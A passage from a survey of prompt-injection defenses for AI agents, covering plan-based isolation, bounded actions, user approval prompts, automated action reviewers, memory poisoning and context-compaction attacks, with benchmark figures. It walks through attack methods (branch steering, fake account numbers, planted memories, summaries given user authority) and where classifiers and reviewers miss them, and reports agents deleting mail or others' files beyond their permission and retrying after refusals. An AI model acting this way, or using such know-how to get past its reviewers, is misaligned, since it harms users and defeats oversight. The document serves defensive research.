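The system writes a new pair of functions at every step, so the agent can adapt to what it finds. On 400 WebArena tasks, it completed 53.55%, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for a version of CaMeL that plans the whole task in advance. The test included no attacks, so it shows only that the protection reduces task completion slightly. The security claim rests on a proof that assumes the system has correctly marked which parts of the page are untrusted.

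### Typed values and bounded actions

Bounded endorsement combines two common replies to the argument: extracting only typed values and narrowing the set of actions. Extracting typed values is not enough by itself, because a yes-or-no answer can still be wrong even though it cannot contain an instruction.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) named the resulting attack branch steering. The attacker changes what the agent observes so that the agent follows a harmful branch of its own plan. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice may trick the agent into clicking it. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier paper's design, in which a trusted model writes all the branches before the agent reads anything, in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The attacks succeeded in 87.8% of 74 configurations, only slightly below the 90.5%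 for an ordinary agent.

Zingrillo and colleagues then limited what each branch may do, such as which websites it may contact and which values it may send. With these limits, no attack succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of its utility. When they switched off the limit each attack was meant to test, 174 of 199 attacks succeeded. Their system does not check whether a branch condition is true. If only untrusted text can establish the condition, the system is supposed to ask the user, so it might well ask about the meeting.

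*Trident* applies both replies to a harder request. The user's manager has forwarded a caterer's email with an invoice and some other requests, and the user tells the agent to deal with them. Before any model reads the email, a separate model drafts rules from the user's request and an administrator's general policy. The rules allow one payment of at most $5,000 to a vendor on file. The email can determine which vendor is paid, but the account number comes from the company's own records, so a false notice of new bank details has no effect. No trusted record contains the amount, so it has to come from the invoice, and only the cap limits it. Because the rules allow only one payment, only the first of the four $120 payments that satisfied Progent's rules would go through here.

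*Trident* tests this on 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with every approval request granted:

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, without approvals | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Progent | 55.7% | 7.0% |
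| Trident | 64.4% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals are secure but complete almost none of the tasks, as expected from the argument. The other systems give untrusted text more influence, and some attacks succeed. Trident does worst on the three tasks that leave the action entirely to untrusted text, where the argument is strongest. Attacks on those tasks succeeded in 13.9% to 27.8% of runs, depending on the model.

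Requiring the user's endorsement would stop the remaining attacks if the user caught them. When a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on these tasks succeeded against Trident.

The last reply is to accept the risk and rely on the model's training, but the risk is greatest when untrusted text must decide the action. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. Standard attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of tests when the user had left the action to outside content, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of tests for the two more specific kinds of request. The detector PIGuard had blocked every standard attack, but it missed 54.2% of rewritten attacks on the open requests and 17.3% on fully specified ones. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever a to-do list contains, an attacker can add an item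 to the list, and the item need not look like an injection.

### Misleading an agent without giving it orders

An attacker can also cause the wrong action without giving the agent any instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this judgment manipulation. A shopping agent may buy a poor product because of planted reviews. An agent that reviews scientific papers may give a paper a higher score because the paper claims that leading experts admire it. The user wants the agent to form an opinion from the text, so a designer cannot solve this by keeping the text out of the decision.

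A forged bug report works the same way. A stranger might send a report containing only a false description, such as a claim that a security check makes a program crash on certain phones. If a coding agent believes the report and removes the check, the attack has succeeded, and the change looks like a normal repair. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports through an isolated reader, which may return only one of three fixed words. This limits the report's influence to log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per call. An order hidden in the report cannot reach the agent, but a convincing forgery still produces the word the attacker wants.

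Qu and colleagues include this problem in a general definition of a secure agent, which they call intent-to-execution integrity. It has four requirements:

- Instruction Integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from the authenticated user. If the user delegates to outside content, such as a recipe, the content may direct actions within the scope of that delegation.
- Data Flow Integrity: values do not go where their origin forbids, such as a password into an outgoing email.
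- Tool Integrity: each tool does only what its description says.
- Judgment Integrity: irrelevant manipulation of the data does not change the agent's decisions.

They argue that these four requirements are jointly sufficient because an agent does only three things: it reasons, constructs tool calls and runs them. Judgment Integrity protects the reasoning, Instruction and Data Flow Integrity protect the calls, and Tool Integrity protects their execution. None of the eleven defenses they rated meets all four. CaMeL fully meets the instruction and data flow requirements but does nothing for judgment or tools.

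To state Judgment Integrity exactly, let *q* be the request, *d* the untrusted data, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. Write *d* ⊕ *δ* for the data after an attacker has added *δ*. The requirement is

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

for every *δ* that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change a correct reasoner's answer. This is weaker than the strict split, because relevant data may still change the decision.

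A policy gate cannot enforce this in general. It would have to determine whether *δ* is irrelevant, which requires working out the correct answer with and without it, and a gate that could do that could do the agent's job. Rules do work when the user has settled in advance what is relevant. For example, if the user asks the agent to buy the cheapest of five listed models, ordinary code can compare the prices without reading the reviews, but no such code exists for a request to buy a good one.

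Qu and colleagues accept that no current technique guarantees Judgment Integrity. They defend it as a target by comparing it to program verification, which defines correctness for whole programs even though its methods work poorly on large ones. That defense is fair, but the definition is unclear about lies. Suppose a fake review says that a pair of headphones broke within a week. Someone who knew the facts would ignore the review, while a careful reader who could not tell it was fake would reasonably think less of the product. The definition does not make clear which of them is the correct reasoner. An agent with only the text cannot meet the first standard, and the second lets the fake review influence the agent.

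A second source, such as the shop's record of who bought the headphones, would help against lies. The officers at SAC similarly dismissed NORAD's false missile warnings by looking at the direct sensor feeds.

### Twelve bits and $500

Designers need to know how much harm an agent can do if an attacker misleads it. Suppose the assistant may make one payment per run, to any of 8 approved payees, for a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $500. An email that determines the payment selects one of 8 × 500 = 4,000 possibilities, which is about 12 bits of influence (log₂ 4,000 ≈ 11.97), but an attacker who fully controls the choice can cost the user at most $500 in that run.

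Let *P* be the set of permitted outcomes and *L*(*a*) the loss from outcome *a*. The amount of influence is log₂|*P*|, while the worst loss is the largest *L*(*a*) in *P*. These can change independently:

| Permission | Outcomes, including no payment | Influence | Worst loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 payees, up to $500 | 4,001 | 12 bits | $500 |
| 16 payees, up to $500 | 8,001 | 13 bits | $500 |
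| 8 payees, up to $1,000 | 8,001 | 13 bits | $1,000 |
| Pay a $40,000 deposit, or don't | 2 | 1 bit | $40,000 |

Doubling the number of payees and doubling the cap each add one bit, but only doubling the cap raises the worst loss. The deposit involves the least influence but is by far the most dangerous. The worst permitted action is therefore a better measure of danger than the number of bits.

The results for Trident support the same conclusion. Its software can limit the number of bits that reach the planner, and a computer-checked proof shows that with a total budget of *b* bits, an attacker can select among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. In the main tests, however, the budgets were too high to have any effect. *Trident* estimates that with GPT-4.1, limiting each of its two budgets to 32 bits would have lowered attack success only from 4.1% to 3.1%, and task completion from 54.2% to 49.0%.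 It also acknowledges that an attacker can use a single bit to select a harmful action if the policy permits that action.

The $500 limit applies to a single run. Misleading emails in twenty runs could cost the user $10,000, so the user also needs a limit across runs. Some losses are harder to foresee than a payment. A false calendar entry is easy to delete, but if the calendar tool sends invitations to addresses in the email, the worst permitted action includes writing to strangers in the user's name. Counting bits is still useful for protecting short secrets such as a PIN.

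### What happened to defenses on AgentDyn

AgentDyn is the benchmark on which Progent lost most of its utility. Li and colleagues combined its 60 open-ended tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. Tasks involve an average of about three applications, such as email, a bank and a shop.

Each task also requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from its surroundings. For example, when a bank transfer exceeds $500, the bank emails a one-time password that the agent must fetch to complete the transfer. A defense that ignores every instruction in tool results will therefore fail. Li and colleagues put injections on web pages only where an outsider could plausibly place them, such as in an advertisement.

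These results are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is its own model. Tool Filter uses the request to select the permitted tools at the start. DRIFT makes an initial plan and has a model judge any departures from it.

| Defense | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
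| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

No defense kept attack success below 5% while completing even a third of the tasks. The detectors ProtectAI and PIGuard could not distinguish helpful instructions from injections. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed unnecessary at first but turned out to be needed. CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because its fixed programs completed none of the tasks.

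The test disadvantages systems that rely on a person. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. This instruction ruled out user endorsement, one of the main replies to the argument. Because every task requires replanning, the results also don't show how much utility these defenses would lose on a normal mixture of tasks.

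Newer models do much better even without an added defense. Without an attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks. The standard attack succeeded against it in 0.9% of cases and a hand-written adaptive attack in 3.0%. Li and colleagues caution that developers have probably trained newer models on the standard wording, and that their own attacks are weak against such models. In *Trident*, attacks on the same model succeeded 12.9% of the time, which supports this caution because many of those injections continued an email or document in its author's own voice.

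### Why agents get more of these tasks

Ma and colleagues observe that users typically delegate details instead of spelling out every action, and Li and colleagues report that open-ended tasks are becoming more common in deployed agents. Neither group counted real requests, but both patterns are to be expected, since a user who already knows every step and value can often use a script. An agent is most useful when the task requires reading something before deciding what to do.

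Longer tasks are also more likely to include a step that depends on untrusted text. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an independent 10% chance of depending on it. A task of three or four steps, the average in AgentDojo, would have no such step about 70% of the time. For a task of seven steps, the average in AgentDyn, the figure falls to 48% (0.9⁷), and for thirty steps it is only 4%. As agents take on longer tasks, a defense that forbids this dependence will block more of what users ask them to do, even if the individual steps stay the same.

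## Asking the user to approve actions

When untrusted text has to influence an action, many products leave the final decision to the user. For example, before the inbox assistant pays the electricity bill, it may show the payee and the amount and wait for a click. By clicking, the user endorses the data, so the protection depends on how carefully people read these prompts.

### When agents ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid the prompts. Users could run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it to limit the damage it can do, or turn off every prompt with the setting `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

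Auto mode is a third option, in which a language model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. File reads, searches and edits inside the project run without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the classifier. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

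OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it has no network access by default and can usually change only the files in the current workspace. It asks the user for approval when it needs to go beyond these limits. In the mode described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. Under the approval policy "never", Codex does not ask, so the second agent has nothing to review.

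Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. Its default mode is called "ask before acting". Another mode, "Act without asking", shows no prompts.

Coding agents usually display the command they want to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt had shown a command but not its effects. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

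Refusing a request may not be enough to enforce a limit. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

### How often people notice

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but they may also reject plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

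To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

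The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing many harmless ones. Some of the decline may also come from which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click without reading get through more of them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it supported the company's change of default.

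Non-programmers did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny each action. For another, a model allowed eight routine actions and asked about the other ten. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

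| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's standing rules, then the user | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The groups with fewer prompts blocked less, which suggests that fatigue was not the whole problem, although a session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to set in. The standing rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Some participants also joined the group after random assignment had ended.

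The 60% in the first row is far above the testers' 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third were about something the user had not requested. An attacker's action would more likely resemble the testers' single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

Experience and knowledge don't seem to make developers more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents.

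### What automated reviewers catch and miss

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool outputs so that an injected instruction cannot reach the classifier, and withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorized.

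In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

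Results against prompt injection look better, but we can learn little about the classifier from them. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with both auto mode and all approval prompts turned off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see in Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, so this was not an adaptive test of either reviewer.

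OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it examines. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer also reads tool outputs. These help it identify what a command will affect, but they may also contain text written by an attacker.

A reviewer needs to know what the user permitted as well as what the action does. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this with routine jobs such as deleting old files. In one, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets but did not say whose files. The agent tried to delete a colleague's, and the reviewer approved. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits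 and had the products' reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

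In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the agent broke only rules that neither the request nor any earlier tool output contained. Counting these as the reviewer's mistakes is somewhat unfair, since nobody had told it the limits. Stronger models did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block.

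The reviewer did not always enforce stated limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A policy gate would have blocked all 30, because it requires authorization however low the risk.

### A forged click

Automated reviewers generally treat the user's message as the source of authority. In tests for *Ajar* (2026), Claude Code's auto mode allowed every call when the instruction was in the user's message. This behavior is reasonable only if the user really gave the instruction.

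In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security showed that Claude for Chrome accepted a simulated click as a real one. According to The Hacker News (2026), another extension in the same browser could use this to start certain built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The user still had to approve before Claude read anything in the default mode, but the task ran silently in "Act without asking" mode. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking".

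Manifold had reported the flaw in May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News found that the flaw was still present in the July version, and found no public response from Anthropic as of 14 July. By then, Anthropic had restricted outside callers to a fixed list of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) comments that this "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it". GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that the extension left beta in late August, but it is unclear whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw by then.

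In this attack, the extension was a confused deputy that used the user's authority for another program, because it had no reliable way to establish who had clicked. The attacker did not need to hide an instruction in an email or web page. Integrity labels would not have helped, because the software would have labeled the forged request as the user's own. Missile crews check launch orders against sealed codes to guard against this kind of forgery.

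### When the user carries out the attack

An attacker can benefit from an action even when the user really did approve it. For example, the assistant's summary might repeat a stranger's false claim that the electricity company has a new bank account. When the payment prompt later shows the same account number, the user approves the payment because the number matches the summary. The money goes to the stranger even though the assistant has followed every technical rule.

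Removing the payment tool would not prevent this, because the user could still make the payment by hand, and a policy gate would have no tool call to check.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that asking a user for endorsement lets an attacker try to manipulate the user's judgment, and that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded misleading text from what their system should prevent. They did not measure how often such text deceives people. Anthropic's work on its classifier offers some indirect evidence. The classifier became worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request when it also received the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Anthropic suspects this was partly because of how the agent framed its actions. A person who approves commands during a session has usually read the agent's messages too.

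### A second key-holder with the same information

For two-person control, the Air Force requires a second person who can detect an incorrect act, and both officers in a missile crew decode the original order. An approval prompt also requires a second person, the user, to approve the action the agent proposes, but the user often sees only the command the agent wrote and the agent's description of it. If a false email misled the agent, the description will probably mislead the user too.

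Users may not be able to tell from a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. The user would see the same prompt in both of the paper's example projects, but the command removes only temporary files in one and the source code and its entire history in the other.

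Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers shows how much two reviewers can overlap when both judge the same command. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 (0.136 × 116), so some commands were evidently harder for both to recognize as dangerous. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

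Real users have an advantage over the testers because they know what they want done. In the example of the old experiment files, the user might have noticed a colleague's name in the list, while the reviewer could not have known that it mattered. The user can notice this only if they can see whose files the command will delete.

### Giving the approver something independent to check

Showing the exact command is not enough, since 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command after seeing it. Yang and colleagues tried also giving automated reviewers tool outputs and facts about the target, such as its owner. This did not help when requests were vague, because knowing who owns a file is useful only if the reviewer also knows whose files the agent may delete. The reviewers approved 58% of forbidden actions without the extra information and 59% with all of it. When the request stated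 its limits, the same information lowered the figure from 9% to 1%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues give the reviewer evidence that does not come from the agent. Their system, Caper, works as follows:

1. It saves a copy of the sandbox in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network off, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It records what happened, including changed files, attempted connections and reads of passwords or other protected data.
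4. A separate model compares this record with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper also blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Reviewers that read only text tended to block the harmful and harmless versions alike, because the command was the same. One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but it ran with other companies' models, so its result does not measure the product Anthropic sells.

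The approver in this test was a model, and people might not read the record any more carefully than they read commands. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues gives some reason to think they might. Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review, though this is only a correlation. Caper also works only for actions that software can undo, such as deleting a file, so it cannot try out a bank transfer.

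For payments, the bank could send the payee and amount to its own app on a separate device, the user's phone, and the user would approve the payment there. A forged click in the browser could not supply this approval, and the agent could not describe one payment while making another. European payment rules already require something similar for many online payments, with an approval code that is valid only for a specific amount and payee.

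A signed payment mandate lets the bank verify what the user approved. The user's device uses a secret key to sign the terms, such as the payee, the amount and an expiry date. The bank uses the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to those terms. If the agent changes the account number, the check fails. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates. The user can sign for one exact purchase, or sign limits in advance so that the agent can buy something while the user is away. With limits signed in advance, misleading text can still determine which of the permitted purchases the agent makes.

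Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's included a second device or a signature, so the case for these designs rests on how they work. The designs prove who approved which terms, but not that the terms were sensible. If the new account number came from a false email, the phone would still display it accurately and the signature would be valid. The user would need another source to detect the fraud. British banks, for example, compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account, which could reveal that the account does not belong to the electricity company.

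## Stored memory and shortened context

A false account number can cause harm days after an agent reads it. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and in a long session the software replaces old messages with a summary. In both cases, the agent later reads text written by a model instead of the original, and the software may treat that text as more trustworthy than the source.

### From Monday's newsletter to Friday's payment

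Suppose the inbox assistant keeps a file of notes about the user's affairs:

1. On Monday the user asks for a summary of the mail. The newsletter claims that the electricity company has a new account number. The claim arrives through the mail tool, so the software can still label it untrusted.
2. The assistant saves a note with the company's name and the new number.
3. On Friday the software starts a new session and loads the notes into the context.
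4. The user asks the assistant to pay the electricity bill. The assistant takes the number from its notes and pays the attacker.

Step 2 loses the provenance because the note records the claim but not who made it. On Friday the note looks just like one the user dictated. Biba's sinking rule does not block the payment, since the new session starts at the user's level and the assistant never reopens the newsletter. Researchers call this attack memory poisoning. The attacker needs only one successful write, and the hostile text does not have to be present when the agent acts.

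Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often step 2 goes wrong. Their test, AuthMem-Bench, has 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact, such as living in Seattle. In the other, the same fact comes from a source that cannot authorize the later action, such as a third party's report. They tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims from the second kind of conversation were stored as if the user had made them. The remaining combination avoided this only by storing none of those claims. On average, the models stored 17.8% of the claims from the second kind of conversation with too much authority and 8.2% with their limits intact, and left out the rest.

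Zhan and colleagues then gave models such memories with no source and asked for an action that depended on them. The models took the action about as often when nobody had authorized it (50.3% of cases) as when the user had (49.4%). Naming the source in the text of the memory reduced the rate of unauthorized actions only to 40.5%, while a separate label stating what the memory could authorize reduced it to 5.8%.

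Companies already try to plant memories in commercial assistants. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. They found more than 50 examples of the technique, which they named AI Recommendation Poisoning, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The researchers counted links, so the figures don't measure how many assistants stored the instructions.

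Laboratory results suggest that many attempts to plant memories could work. In *Hidden in Memory*, assistants running on GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the memories attackers tried to plant. Stored memories led to the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. However, *Bad Memory* (2026) found that attack success and persistence varied substantially between systems and models.

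### What compaction leaves out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears the limit, the software has a model summarize it, discards the history and continues from the summary. This process is called context compaction, and a long task may go through it dozens of times.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) found that compacting the context earlier or later barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long coding and research tasks. But the summaries lost rules. One benchmark asks agents to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online or deriving their version from it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the summarizing prompt asked for constraints. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

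Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. When the context was next compacted, the summary lost 6% of the user's requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The lost rules did not explain cheating in this study, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

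Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that compaction can change an agent's behavior. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when a scripted user told it to continue, it deleted mail in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those. Restating the instruction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so an agent may ignore the limit even when the limit is in its context.

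An incident in February 2026 prompted the experiment. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) reports that during compaction, an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting, and then deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review.

Cerruti and colleagues built EAL-Bench to test how agents handle permissions that change over time when there is no attacker. In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows this to lunches. Later, an accounting record with no authority lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that keeps the agent's memory adds refreshments to the permission, and a second model places a forbidden order.

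When the first model wrote its memory from the full history at once, in structured records, the second model carried out 0.8% of unauthorized requests. When the first model updated the records piece by piece, the figure was 27.7%. It sometimes recorded a remark as a new permission or failed to save a genuine change, which could leave a revoked permission in force. Once the memory contained a false permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, it did so in 1 of 390 trials.

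### A summary in the user's place

Compaction can also give an attacker's text the user's authority. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the summary as a user message. A policy gate such as Progent, which derives its rules from the latest user message, would treat the summary as the user's request.

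In one example, the user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment. The context summary then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and the next policy permits only that transfer.

Progent normally writes its initial policy once per session, so this attack requires a version that writes a new one for each request. Fei and colleagues used such a version because the frozen policy let the agent finish only 7 of 60 second tasks, compared with 41 for the new one. They then varied what the policy writer read after compaction:

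| Text in the latest user message | Policies that permit the attacker's transfer |
| --- | --- |
| "Please continue from where we left off" | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, repeated | 0 of 30 |
| The summary | 17 of 30 |
| "Please continue", with the same summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 |

These tests used small, older models to write the summaries. Newer models marked injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, and the policy then rarely included those details. But the newer models usually left false data unmarked. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice stated the attacker's account number as fact instead. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases when it was based on the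 summary, and in none when it was based on the user's own messages.

A better summary cannot fully solve this. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a policy accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and *p*₂ the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Fei and colleagues prove that if the policy writer sees only text, with no independent record of who wrote which part, then

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≤ *V*,

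where *V* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well anyone could tell them apart. If *V* is 0.1, a policy that accepts 95% of genuine numbers must accept at least 85% of forged ones. For a perfect imitation *V* is 0, so the policy accepts both equally often. An injected instruction is easier to catch because honest notices rarely contain anything like it.

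Their remedy, the witnessed-request gate, gives the agent and the policy writer different texts. The agent still reads the summary, while the policy writer reads only the user's messages:

1. When a user message arrives, trusted software attaches a number and a cryptographic tag that the agent cannot forge.
2. At compaction, the software copies all these messages word for word and signs the ordered list.
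3. Before anyone writes a new policy, the gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If a check fails, it installs a policy that permits nothing.

The count lets the gate detect when an attacker who can edit the saved session has removed the user's latest message, such as a cancellation. A version of the gate without the count accepted the shortened message list in all 76 trials, while the full gate rejected it every time. The attacker can therefore still stop the agent from working, but cannot shape the policy.

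Fei and colleagues ran 40 attacked tasks to the end:

| Policy writer reads | Agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| New request only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's verified messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's verified messages | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full history | 2 | 27 |

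In this test, moving the summary out of the user's message worked almost as well as the gate. The gate is still useful because, in the rent example, a policy based only on "pay this month's rent" left the payee open in every session. The gate adds less than half a millisecond per request, but nobody has tested it in a finished product. OpenAI made a simpler change in October 2026, when Codex's automated reviewer began attributing summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

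The gate protects only what the user has stated. If the user relies on a document for the account number, the policy writer still can't distinguish a genuine document from a forged one.

### SPA and tasks that span several requests

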